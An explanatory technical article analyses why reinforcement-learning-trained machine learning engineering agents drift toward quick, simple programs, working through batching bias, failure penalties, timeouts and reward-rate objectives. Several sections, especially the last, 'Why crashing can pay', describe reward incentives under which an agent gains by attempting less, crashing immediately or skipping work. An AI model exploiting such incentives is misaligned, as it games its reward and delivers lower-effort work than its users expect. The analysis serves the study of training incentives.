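# Bias toward fast, low-ambition solutions in machine learning engineering agents trained by reinforcement learning

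## How agents are trained on the scores of the models they build

A machine learning engineering agent is a language model that writes and runs code to build a machine learning model for a given task, such as recognising plant diseases in photographs or predicting from the wording of a request whether a stranger will grant it. Developers can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent tries many solutions, and the reward for each is the finished model's score on data it was not trained on. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that solutions with high rewards become more likely.

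Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026; first version September 2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that one such agent gradually came to write only programs that finish almost immediately during its training. On a text classification task, it settled on linear logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A slower random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.65.

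Nobody had asked that agent to be quick. Following a single program through the training loop helps show how a preference for speed could arise anyway.

### One training step

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, on tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. One of the tasks, random-acts-of-pizza, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza. The step begins with a prompt that gives the goal (predict the probability that a request succeeded), the location of the data files, the available software packages and the required format of the answer. The prompt also includes a sample record with fields such as the text of the request, the age of the requester's account and the number of earlier comments.

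The agent replies with a plan of three to five sentences and then a program in a block of code. The program loads the data, turns the text into numbers, trains a model, applies the model to requests whose outcomes it has no access to, and writes the predictions to a file. It runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and its running time is by far the most variable part of the step. A program might fit a logistic regression in a moment or spend hours training a neural network.

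A grader then compares the predictions with the true outcomes. For the pizza task, it uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful request has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.65 is small.

The agent's reward is the grader's score. Yang and colleagues flipped the sign for competitions where lower scores are better. A program that fails earns −10, plus 0.1 for each recognisable step it completed before failing. Valid scores generally lie between −1 and 1, so the difference in reward between failing and finishing is much larger than the difference between a mediocre model and a good one.

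Each update of the agent uses 128 programs. Yang and colleagues repeated these updates until the rewards levelled off, which took one to three days per task on eight A100 GPUs.

### From a score to a change in the policy

The policy is the agent's current set of probabilities of writing each possible program. Training changes the policy by changing the language model's parameters, written θ. The usual recipe is the policy gradient, which for an agent that writes one program per prompt comes to

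$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s* is the prompt, *a* is the program (the "action" in reinforcement learning), π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy writes that program in answer to that prompt, and *J* is the expected reward. The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make *a* more likely. The last factor, *Â*, is an estimate of the advantage, which is the program's reward minus the reward expected from the policy. The update makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the adjustment grows with the difference between the actual and expected reward. 𝔼 is the average over the programs that the policy writes, which in practice the algorithm takes over a batch.

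Everything in the formula except the advantage comes from the model, so algorithms in this family differ largely in how they estimate the reward expected from the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually trains a second network, the value function, to predict rewards. The advantage is then roughly the reward received minus the reward predicted. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the common setting of 0.2, raising a good choice's probability stops improving the training objective once that probability is 20% higher than when the agent made the choice. Yang and colleagues used PPO with this setting and a second Qwen2.5-3B as the value function.

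A value function of that size takes a lot of memory and compute, so group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. The agent answers the same prompt many times (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. A program's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt because a program's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other programs in its group.

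For example, suppose a group holds eight programs, seven scoring 0.64 and one scoring 0.65. The better program has an advantage of about 2.65 and the others about −0.38 each, so a lead of 0.01 produces a strong push toward the better program. If one of the seven instead crashes and scores −10, its advantage is about −2.65, while the program at 0.65 drops to 0.380 and the six still at 0.64 rise to 0.378. The update then mostly discourages crashing and barely favors the better program over the other six.

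Neither method's estimate includes running time, so if running time affects what the agent learns, it must do so in some other way. An obvious candidate is how the training system collects its batches.

### When some programs take a second and others take hours

PPO, as Schulman and colleagues described it, trains synchronously. Several copies of the policy gather experience for the same number of steps, the algorithm updates the policy from all of it, and the cycle repeats. This suits the simulated robots and Atari games on which they tested PPO, where one step takes about as long as another. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observe that traditional reinforcement learning treats every action as taking the same unit of time.

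Programs that train models can differ greatly in running time, which makes synchronous reinforcement learning inefficient. If 128 machines run one program each, and 127 finish within a second while the last takes three hours, a synchronous system leaves 127 machines idle for the rest of the three hours and does not update the policy until the last program finishes. Yang and colleagues reject waiting for every program as wasteful and unworkable at scale, because training a model for a hard problem can take days.

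Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the agent from finished programs while others are still running. Many such systems divide the work between "actors", which run programs and send back the results, and a "learner", which computes the updates. In Yang and colleagues' algorithm, the agent writes more programs than one update requires, and the update goes ahead as soon as enough of them have finished.

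Asynchronous training keeps the machines busy, but the learner averages over programs as they finish, while the policy gradient requires an average over programs as the policy writes them. The two averages may differ. During one three-hour run, another machine has time for 10,800 one-second programs, ignoring the time the agent takes to write them. The slow program's result reaches the learner late, perhaps after the policy has changed. If the program exceeds the time limit, the system stops it and counts it as a failure, however good its model would have been.

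### MLE-bench and the nanoGPT speedrun

Much of the research on these agents uses one of two testing grounds, and they treat time very differently.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from OpenAI, collects 75 past Kaggle competitions. Each comes with a description, a dataset, grading code that runs locally, and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. *MLE-bench* estimates that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, excluding model training time, while 15 would take more than ten hours. In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours and one A10 GPU per competition, and the main score is the share of attempts good enough for a Kaggle medal. The 24 hours cover the whole attempt, so the agent can use them for a single long training run or hundreds of short ones.

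The best agent of 2024 won medals in 16.9% of competitions. By February 2026, the top score on the leaderboard in the benchmark's public repository, *MLE-Bench*, was 61.33% among entries not flagged for leaked test answers and 77.78% among flagged entries. Most of these agents prompt a large model repeatedly without training it further. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small model on twelve of the competitions. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment of more than 200 Kaggle challenges meant for both training and testing.

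One leak affects the pizza task. According to the repository, a field containing the username of the person who gave the pizza reveals the outcome and allows perfect prediction, and the maintainers think the competition should be removed. Scores around 0.65 suggest that the programs Yang and colleagues describe did not use the field, but the leak still makes the task an awkward basis for a claim about what the best solution would have been.

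The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a neural network as fast as possible, on eight H100 GPUs, to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text (*modded-nanogpt* repository). Validation loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not trained on. The target matches researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that this reproduction took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024. By January 2025, contestants had cut the time to three minutes. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the network hints based on short sequences of text (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026).

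Researchers have turned the contest into tests for agents. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, an agent gets the training script behind one record and has to reproduce the next improvement. The benchmark covers 19 records. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network and the data but changes the goal. Every run lasts 25 minutes, and the reward is one divided by the validation loss.

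The goal of the original speedrun is a short running time. MLE-bench scores only the quality of the predictions, so an agent gets no credit for finishing before its 24-hour limit.

### Three meanings of "fast and low-ambition"

The phrase can describe three different things. The first is a program's running time, which can be measured directly. The second is the agent's use of a stock technique when something more elaborate might do better, and judging this requires reading the code. The third is a ceiling, where the best score among many sampled programs stops rising even if the average score keeps improving. The pizza result makes these easy to confuse because logistic regression is both quick and simple.

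Speed and simplicity don't necessarily go together. The speedrun records are extremely fast but complex. Brunborg's list of the techniques behind them includes low-precision arithmetic, custom GPU code for one kind of matrix multiplication and dozens of other refinements, some of which gave gains of less than half a percent. Grid search is slow but unimaginative, because it trains the same kind of model again for every combination of settings on a list. One of the slower programs in the pizza experiment used grid search and scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, so an agent that replaced that program with logistic regression lost nothing.

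Reinforcement learning can fail to improve an agent's best results even when running time plays no part. When Si and colleagues fixed the length of every nanoGPT run, reinforcement learning raised the average reward but not the best, as the agent converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. There was a similar result earlier in mathematics, where the agent writes answers and runs no training programs. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among several attempts correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct.

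Falling running times alone do not show whether the agent's methods became cruder, or whether it can no longer produce better models or has merely stopped wasting computation. The best score also depends on how many programs are sampled, so claims about it need to take that number into account. On the pizza task, the best of 8 programs from a trained agent scored 0.621 and the best of 64 scored 0.663, while sampling 128 or 256 made almost no further difference.

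## Mathematical analysis of why quick programs are reinforced

Yang and colleagues argue that the policy drifts toward quick programs because, in any stretch of training, more quick programs than slow ones reach the learner, so the quick ones have more influence on the policy. They use duration weighting to correct for this imbalance.

The count does not hold for a system in which each machine takes a new program as soon as it finishes the last one. A system that keeps only the first programs to finish does favor quick ones, but the size of this bias depends very little on how long the slow ones take. Even then, extra quick programs in a batch make the agent prefer them to better, slower ones only if something also distorts the advantages, which the reward of −10 for failure can do.

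### The frequency argument and duration weighting

Let *T* be a period of training and Δt the running time of a program *x*. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of completed samples of *x* as

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Every completed sample adds a term to the policy gradient, so the total contribution of *x* is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\; \hat{A}_x$$

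where *Â* is the average advantage of *x*. The supposed bias comes from the running time in the denominator. If the policy writes two programs equally often, and one takes 1 second while the other takes 100, the quick one contributes 100 times as many terms. The 2025 preprint mentions a milder case, training a model for 1 or 10 epochs (passes through the data), where the ratio would be about ten.

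To cancel the denominator, Yang and colleagues multiply each sample's contribution by its running time:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

They also divide each running time by the average for the batch, so that long runs do not produce enormous updates.

An appendix to the 2026 version supports the rule with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each sample gets a weight equal to its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. Here the first distribution is the policy, *p*(*a*), and the second is the stream of finished programs, which Yang and colleagues take to be

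$$p_{\text{obs}}(a) = \frac{p(a)}{Z\,\Delta t_a}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \frac{p(b)}{\Delta t_b}$$

The weight is then *Z*Δt. Since *Z* is the same for every program, weighting by Δt alone gives an update in the right direction.

The published algebra mistakenly inverts the constant and treats it as independent of θ, although *Z* changes whenever the policy does. Neither error affects the direction of an update, because the constant is positive either way. Dividing Δt by its batch average also corrects the update's size. Programs drawn from the biased stream have an average running time of 1/*Z*, so the division gives *Z*Δt, which is the importance weight.

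The proof assumes that quick programs reach the learner in proportion to π/Δt. Neither the proof nor the counting argument establishes this.

### What a busy machine completes

Consider one machine that takes a new program from the policy each time it finishes one. The policy writes the 1-second and the 100-second program with equal probability, so the average running time is 50.5 seconds. In 10,100 seconds the machine completes about 200 programs, roughly 100 of each. It spends 99% of its time on the slow ones, but the learner receives equal numbers. The formula above would give 5,050 quick programs and about 50 slow ones. (This comparison and the other worked examples below are original calculations, not results from the papers.)

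With *N* such machines, the long-run count is

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, N T}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\Delta t_b}$$

The denominator is now the average running time over all programs, so it is the same for every program. Slow programs reduce the total number of completions but not their own share of them. Here π is each program's share of the programs written. Yang and colleagues' formula would be right if π were instead the share of machine time that each program received, for example if half the machines ran only quick programs.

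All the machines draw programs from the same policy, so if half the programs are slow, each machine will complete one quick program on average before it draws a slow one. The original count holds only if a machine keeps drawing quick programs, which would let it run thousands of one-second programs during another machine's three-hour run.

If the learner already receives programs in proportion to π, weighting them by duration introduces a bias. In the example, the slow programs would make up half the batch but receive 99% of the weight.

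Some large training systems work much like this busy machine. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a general-purpose language model, describes a system that caps the number of samples in progress and sends out the next prompt once enough samples have finished, whichever prompts they belonged to. Short samples dominate the first batches, and then the mix of lengths settles. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, describes the same start-up problem. Short samples finish first, so a learner that takes samples in order of arrival could pick up a false association between length and reward. The system therefore generates several batches' worth of samples before the first update, which gives the long ones time to finish. It then sorts the waiting samples by length and fills each batch from across the range.

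A start-up bias should fade as the slow runs finish. It could still have a lasting effect if the first few updates make slow programs much rarer, because the system would then launch fewer of them.

The closest test of the frequency argument is in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes asynchronous training of a machine learning engineering agent. The agent writes 16 programs for each prompt, and the group enters a queue for the learner once all 16 have run. Asynchronous training cut the average time per training step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes over 40 matched steps. Because quick or immediately failing tasks might crowd out the rest, *Frontis-MA1* also reports how often each task came up. In two runs, every task stayed within two steps of the median, with coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.56% and 2.06%. If completions were inversely proportional to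 running time, tasks with slow programs would have fallen far behind. The count does not compare quick and slow programs for the same task, but those enter the queue as a group, which keeps the quick ones from displacing the slow ones.

Slow programs can also drop out of an asynchronous system because long runs start under older versions of the policy, and many systems discard samples that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found in an experiment with a fixed policy that prompts with lower accuracy tended to produce older samples. A filter based on age alone would therefore preferentially remove harder examples. Training with such a filter gave a higher late-stage reward than synchronous training, which may partly reflect easier data. The experiments concern language models that reason and use tools, but the same filter would remove programs with long running times. The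 bias would depend on the age limit, and a program that always exceeded it would never reach the learner.

### Keeping the first programs to finish

Yang and colleagues' own algorithm has a more direct source of bias, because it updates the policy from the first programs to finish. In each round it starts *m* × *B* new programs, where *B* is the batch size and *m* is a multiplier.

With the paper's batch size of *B* = 128 and an assumed *m* = 2, 256 programs start together. If 40% are quick and the slow ones differ slightly in running time, about 102 quick programs finish first, and the first 26 or so of the 154 slow ones fill the remaining places. Slow programs then make up 60% of what the policy writes but only 20% of the batch.

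Every quick program gets in, while a slow one has a chance of about one in six. To restore the balance, each slow program needs six times the weight of a quick one. It makes no difference whether the slow programs take ten seconds or three hours, because only the order of finishing counts. More generally, if *f* is the quick share of the programs written, the relative weight required is

$$w = \frac{m(1-f)}{1-mf} \qquad \text{for } f < \frac{1}{m}$$

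Duration weighting uses the ratio of running times instead. One high-scoring pizza program in the paper, which used grid search to choose among 96 combinations of random forest settings, took 115 seconds and scored 0.66. If a batch mixes such programs with one-second programs, duration weighting makes each slow one count 115 times as much. The 26 slow programs then receive about 97% of the batch's weight, although their proper share is 60%.

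| Quick programs, as a share of those written | Quick programs in the batch | Slow programs in the batch | Relative weight a slow program needs | Duration weight (115 s against 1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 102 | 2.25 | 115 |
| 20% | 51 | 77 | 2.7 | 115 |
| 40% | 102 | 26 | 6 | 115 |
| 45% | 115 | 13 | 11 | 115 |
| 60% | 128 | 0 | no weight works | no slow program to weight |

*Original calculation for B = 128 and m = 2; average numbers of programs, rounded.*

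Once 60% of programs are quick, about 154 of the 256 finish early and fill the batch by themselves. A slow program would enter the batch by chance in fewer than one update in a thousand. Duration weighting cannot help at this point, because it only multiplies the contributions of programs already in the batch.

Real running times do not fall neatly into two groups. If they vary continuously and *m* = 2, the batch contains every program faster than the median running time and none of the slower ones. The included programs therefore need no correction relative to one another. If training then makes these faster programs more likely, the median falls and the next batch has an earlier cutoff.

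This analysis assumes that the system abandons unfinished programs. The published algorithm suggests this, since it starts each round with new programs, but Yang and colleagues do not specify what happens to the unfinished ones. They also give no value for *m* and no time limit. If *m* = 1, the update would wait for every program, and the order in which they finish would have no effect.

It is also unclear whether the original drift occurred under this algorithm. Yang and colleagues recorded the fall in running times using HybridFlow, an existing framework whose open-source version is called veRL. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses veRL as its example of ordinary synchronous training. Yang and colleagues run the agent's code inside the reward function, and a synchronous system would normally wait for all the rewards before updating. If the run that produced the drift worked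 that way, quick programs could not have displaced slow ones.

Gao and colleagues also launch extra work and keep what finishes first. They start 1.25 times as many prompts as they need, and 1.25 times as many answers to each. They warn that systematically leaving out long prompts would distort the training data and could harm the model, so they put the excluded prompts in a queue. When enough have accumulated, the system runs a special round in which it waits for every answer. Their accuracy curves were nearly identical to those of standard synchronous training.

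That safeguard may protect a machine learning engineering agent less well. It ensures that every prompt is eventually included, but in ordinary rounds the answers that finish first still displace slower answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each Kaggle task, so nearly all the competition was between programs for the same task. A system would have to carry over the running programs themselves to protect slow methods.

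*TAILROLL* (2026) lists three systems that defer unfinished answers to later steps, including the one used for the language model Kimi k1.5. It also argues for stopping early, because once enough answers to a prompt have finished to estimate the group's average reward, one more late answer may add little and delay everything else. This is reasonable if the late answer is similar to the others. But when the answers are programs that train models, a long running time often means a different method, such as a larger model or a wider search, so the late programs may be the ones the learner has the least data on.

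*Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a small language model for mathematics, considers the same choice and opts to wait. Filling a buffer with whichever groups of answers finished first would have been faster, but the paper rejects this because it could teach the model to shorten its reasoning and could overrepresent easy problems. It presents both as potential biases and does not measure either.

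### Why extra quick programs are not enough

A batch with too many quick programs does not necessarily teach an agent to prefer them. Suppose the agent can write only two programs, both of which always work. The quick one scores 0.64, and the slow one scores 0.67, the higher score Yang and colleagues show for a run with duration weighting. If the agent writes each half the time, the expected reward is 0.655, so the quick program has an advantage of −0.015 and the slow one has an advantage of +0.015. Each extra copy of the quick program in the batch therefore makes the agent less likely to write it.

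To put this generally, let *p* be the probability of the slow program and *d* its lead in score. Let *c* be the factor by which the batch over- or underrepresents each program compared with the policy, so that both factors equal 1 in an unbiased batch. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each program, the expected change in the log-odds of the slow program is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,d\,\big[(1-p)\,c_{\text{slow}} + p\,c_{\text{quick}}\big]$$

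If the slow program is better, no part of this expression can be negative. Oversampling changes the term in brackets, which affects the speed of learning but not its direction.

In the case with 40% quick programs, the batch contains twice the proper share of quick ones and a third of the proper share of slow ones. The bracket is 1.33, so the policy moves toward the slow program a third faster than with an unbiased batch. With 60% quick programs and no slow ones in the batch, the bracket is 0.67. The policy still moves toward the slow program, at two-thirds of the normal speed, because the quick program scores below expectation. The result would be the same if the frequency argument were right and completions were proportional to 1/Δt.

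This depends on exact advantages, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate them. PPO's value function learns from the rewards that reach the learner. If only quick programs reach it, the predicted value gradually falls to 0.64, their advantage shrinks to zero, and the policy stops changing. With GRPO, this happens immediately, because every program in a group with identical rewards has an advantage of zero. In both cases, the agent does not learn that the slow program is better, but it does not come to favor the quick one either. The pizza agent did come to favor quick programs, so this cannot be the full explanation.

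### How a penalty for failure changes the comparison

Failure was common at the start of Yang and colleagues' training. They chose tasks on which the untrained model could produce a valid submission, and they used 128 samples partly because the model generally needed about that many to produce one.

If 40% of the programs in the example fail and earn −10, while the quick and slow programs make up 30% each, the expected reward falls to −3.61. The quick program's advantage rises to 4.25 and the slow one's to 4.28, so training strongly reinforces both. The difference in quality between the two is only 0.7% of either advantage.

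The total push toward a program is its advantage multiplied by the number of times it appears in the batch. If the quick and slow programs start with equal probabilities, the quick one becomes more likely relative to the slow one if it appears just 0.7% more often. Selecting programs in the order they finish can easily produce this difference. If the failures are also quick, 70% of the programs finish early, and with *m* = 2 no slow program enters the batch, so the quick program gets all the positive reinforcement. Without failures, a batch with no slow programs would have pushed the policy toward the slow program or left it unchanged.

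The imbalance is even greater at the start of training. In a batch with 126 failures, one quick success and one slow success, the successes have advantages of 10.47 and 10.50, respectively. Whichever kind of program the agent happens to get working more often at this stage will therefore receive much more reinforcement, almost regardless of its score.

The effect can also occur in synchronous training, where the system waits for every program. Suppose the policy writes 35% quick programs, 25% slow ones and 40% failures. The quick program's push is 0.35 × 4.25, or about 1.49, and the slow program's is 0.25 × 4.28, or about 1.07. Both gain at the expense of failures, but the quick program gains faster because it is more common. Quick programs could well be more common at first, because simple code offers fewer chances to make a mistake. Yang and colleagues also limit the agent's reply, including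 the plan, to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for an elaborate program.

Once failures become rare, updates depend mainly on the difference in reward between the two working programs, and the slow program's probability starts to recover. This recovery can be extremely slow. If the slow program's probability has fallen to 1%, each update changes the log-odds by about 1/700 as much as the update that favored the quick program in the synchronous example. Algorithms such as GRPO, which divide advantages by their spread, partly offset this when the remaining rewards are all close together, but only if the batch contains a slow program.

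Duration weighting would also counteract this effect, because it multiplies the slow program's contribution to the gradient by the program's running time. Yang and colleagues found that duration weighting improved the agent's results by a few percent, which could happen even if their explanation for the bias is wrong.

The alternative is to rescale the rewards. *Frontis-MA1* observes that when the range of possible scores is much wider than the range the agent currently reaches, meaningfully different programs get nearly identical rewards. It therefore sets each task's range from scores the agent has achieved. The best score so far earns 1. The bottom of the range is below the 16th-best score by a quarter of the gap between the two, and anything lower earns 0. If the best score on the pizza task were 0.67 and the 16th-best 0.63, the range would run from 0.62 to 0.67. Without the formula's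 optional exponent, a program scoring 0.64 would then earn 0.4 and one scoring 0.67 would earn 1.

Yang and colleagues tried normalizing rewards to a range from 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference. This result could count against the importance of the penalty only if the normalization changed the size of the penalty relative to other differences in reward. Compressing the whole range from −10 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1 would shrink every difference by the same factor, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.67 would remain just as small compared with the penalty for failure. They do not describe the procedure in enough detail to tell whether the relative penalty changed.

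### The risk of running out of time

If there is a time limit, the penalty also gives the agent a direct reason to avoid slow programs. Yang and colleagues mention that slower programs "might often time out". They do not state the reward for a timeout, but a program stopped before it writes its predictions has no valid submission to grade, so under their scheme it would earn −10 plus at most 0.7 in partial credit.

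Suppose the quick program always finishes and scores 0.64. The slow one scores 0.67 but has a probability ε of exceeding the limit and earning −10. Their average rewards are equal when

$$0.67\,(1-\varepsilon) - 10\,\varepsilon = 0.64$$

which gives ε = 0.03/10.67, or about 0.28%. If the slow program fails more often than once in about 356 runs, the quick program has the higher average reward. For the smaller gain from 0.64 to 0.65, the limit is about one failure in 1,065 runs.

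| Score of the slow program (quick program: 0.64) | Failure earns −10 | Failure earns −1 | Failure earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.09% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.67 | 0.28% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

*Original calculation: the extra risk of failure at which the slow program loses its lead in average reward.*

Risks of this size can come largely from causes outside the program. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, packing many sandboxes onto one machine can distort time-dependent measurements because other jobs interfere, so its developers reserve a special priority class for jobs where this matters. A program that normally finishes just within the limit could exceed it on a busy machine, whereas a one-second program would not. One such timeout in a few hundred runs would be enough to cancel a gain of 0.03.

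Duration weighting is meant to protect slow programs, but with a time limit it can discourage those that have even a tiny chance of timing out. A program that the system stops has the longest possible running time, so if that time counts in full, its penalty gets the largest weight in the batch. For example, if the limit is one hour and a slow program normally finishes in 115 seconds, a timeout counts 31 times as much as a success, and the tolerable risk of a timeout falls from about one in 356 to one in 11,000.

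These figures describe the incentive in the rewards, which the agent may not follow exactly. With 128 programs per batch, a failure rate of 0.28% would produce only about one failure every three batches, even if every program were slow. PPO's limit on each update also reduces the effect of a rare, very large penalty.

An agent trying to maximize its average reward on this scale should avoid the slow program. But Yang and colleagues mainly judge the trained agent by its best score among 128 programs, which failed programs do not lower. An agent that always attempted the slow program and timed out half the time would almost certainly score 0.67 on that measure, even though its average reward would be about −4.7.

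The agent may also be able to discover the time limit only by exceeding it. Yang and colleagues' example prompt for the pizza task does not mention a limit. The prompts for *Frontis-MA1* on MLE-bench do state how long a run may take, and they tell the agent to leave enough time to write its predictions. Its developers also wrote instructions for selecting the examples used to train the model before reinforcement learning. These say to drop a repair that merely avoids a timeout or a memory problem by cutting the data, the number of training rounds or the complexity of the model, unless it also introduces a reusable improvement. Such a repair may well succeed, but it would teach the agent to respond to a time limit by attempting less.

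## Mathematical analysis of when speed should be rewarded

A preference for quick programs could be sensible, because computing time costs money and a machine running one program cannot use that time for others. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo et al., 2024) gives the example of rented GPUs, where training a network for twice as many epochs may cost twice as much. Training an agent only on scores ignores this cost, and one remedy is to include it in the reward.

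Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015), in *Optimal Nudging*, illustrate the argument with a game in which a player gains a dollar for winning and loses a dollar for losing. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a hasty one wins only 60% of the time but takes about 10. The cautious strategy is better for a single game, but the hasty one is better for someone who plays all day, because it earns about 2 cents per move on average instead of 1.

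Ignoring how much of the budget each trial uses can be a mistake even if only the best result counts. Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, study methods that use a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. They prove that a standard rule that ignores budget use can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible search. In their example, the rule uses the whole budget on one trial, although many trials that each needed little of the budget, and were almost as promising, would on average have found something far better.

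### Reward per unit of time

Tian and Yang built a training method on this idea. They judge a policy by its reward rate, which is the total reward divided by the total time spent earning it:

$$\rho = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \cdots + \delta_n}$$

Here *r* is the reward for a program, δ is its running time, and the sums run over a large number *n* of programs written by the policy.

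This objective comes from the study of semi-Markov decision processes, which model decisions where actions can take different lengths of time. Researchers have been designing learning algorithms for these processes since the 1990s, and *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proves that one family of these algorithms converges. *Continuous Time Associative Bandit Problems* (György, Kocsis and colleagues, 2007) studies a simpler case that resembles writing one program per prompt. The learner sees some information, chooses from a fixed list of actions, and receives a reward after a random delay.

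Tian and Yang's method puts a price on time. It replaces each reward with an adjusted reward,

$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

where ρ̂ estimates how much reward the agent could earn per second by using its time well. A ten-second program comes out ahead only if it earns more than the agent could otherwise have earned in ten seconds. PPO then trains the agent on the adjusted rewards.

The correct penalty per unit of time is the reward rate of the best policy, which the agent has not found yet. György and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates the rate of every possible policy. This quickly becomes impossible, since ten actions and 64 situations allow 10<sup>64</sup> policies. Tian and Yang instead approximate Dinkelbach iteration, a 1967 method for maximizing a ratio. It starts with a guess at the penalty, finds the option with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty for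 the time taken, makes that option's reward rate the new penalty, and repeats until the penalty stops changing.

Four options from Tian and Yang's simulations show how this works. The highest adjusted reward at each price is in bold.

| Option | Reward | Time | Price 0 | Price 0.30 | Price 0.475 | Price 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0.90 | 3.0 | **0.90** | 0.00 | −0.525 | −0.60 |
| Decoy | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.57 | **0.21** | 0.00 | −0.03 |
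| Best | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.025** | **0.00** |
| Fast | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.075 | −0.09 |

*Original calculation from the rewards and times in Tian and Yang's simulations.*

With no time penalty, Trap ranks first because it has the largest reward. Its rate, 0.90/3.0 = 0.30, becomes the penalty per unit of time. Decoy then ranks first by a narrow margin, and its rate of 0.475 becomes the next penalty. Best now ranks first, and its rate of 0.50 becomes the penalty after that. Best still ranks first at this penalty, so the process stops. Its adjusted reward is zero because its reward equals its total time penalty.

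If these were the agent's only choices, dividing each reward by its time would give the same answer directly. Subtracting the agent's overall reward rate for each unit of time used becomes useful when the agent faces several situations. In another simulated situation, a slow option earns 1.80 in 2 units of time and a fast one earns 1.00 in 1 unit, so the fast option has the higher rate. But if the agent can earn only 0.7 per unit of time across all situations, subtracting 0.7 for each unit leaves 0.40 for the slow option and 0.30 for the fast one. Maximizing the overall reward rate can therefore favor a slow action.

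For real programs, the agent has to estimate the reward rate ρ from past attempts. Tian and Yang fit a probability distribution to the accumulated rewards and times, simulate 1,000 batches from it, and calculate the reward rate of each. They use the 95th percentile as the estimate, ρ̂, because they want the rate of a policy that always takes the option with the highest adjusted reward, and that rate should be above the current average. The method also discounts old evidence by 70% at each training step.

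They prove that the price ends up close to the correct value if the estimates are accurate enough, but the guarantee is weak when running times vary widely. Let *R* be the longest possible time divided by the shortest, and suppose each estimate is within a factor of 1 + γ of its target. In the long run, the price is then at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{R\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)\rho^*$$

where ρ\* is the best possible rate. On most Kaggle tasks, Tian and Yang count running times from 0.1 to 600 seconds, so *R* is 6,000. An error of just 0.02% then makes the lower bound negative, and therefore useless. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, while failed programs earn −10.

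In simulations, the method performed about as well as or better than György and colleagues' algorithm, without searching through every policy. However, the average times of the simulated options differed by less than a factor of ten. The main evidence that the method works for actual programs is that it achieved higher average scores on Kaggle tasks within a fixed time budget.

### Why crashing can pay

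Penalizing time creates an incentive to fail quickly. If a failed program received zero reward before the penalty, its adjusted reward would be −ρ̂δ, which is highest when the program crashes on its first line.

With a time penalty of 0.64 per second, a 1-second program that scores 0.64 has an adjusted reward of zero, while a 115-second program that scores 0.66 has −72.9. These programs are similar to the pizza programs described earlier. A program that crashes after 0.1 seconds gets −0.064, far above the slow program and just below the quick one. If the agent overestimates the penalty by 12%, the crashing program has a higher adjusted reward than both.

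Doing nothing can be the right choice under this objective. Tian and Yang's simulations include a "skip" action, which earns no reward but takes little time. Skipping a poor opportunity makes sense if the next one may be better. That reason doesn't apply to an agent training on a single Kaggle competition, because it gets the same competition again.

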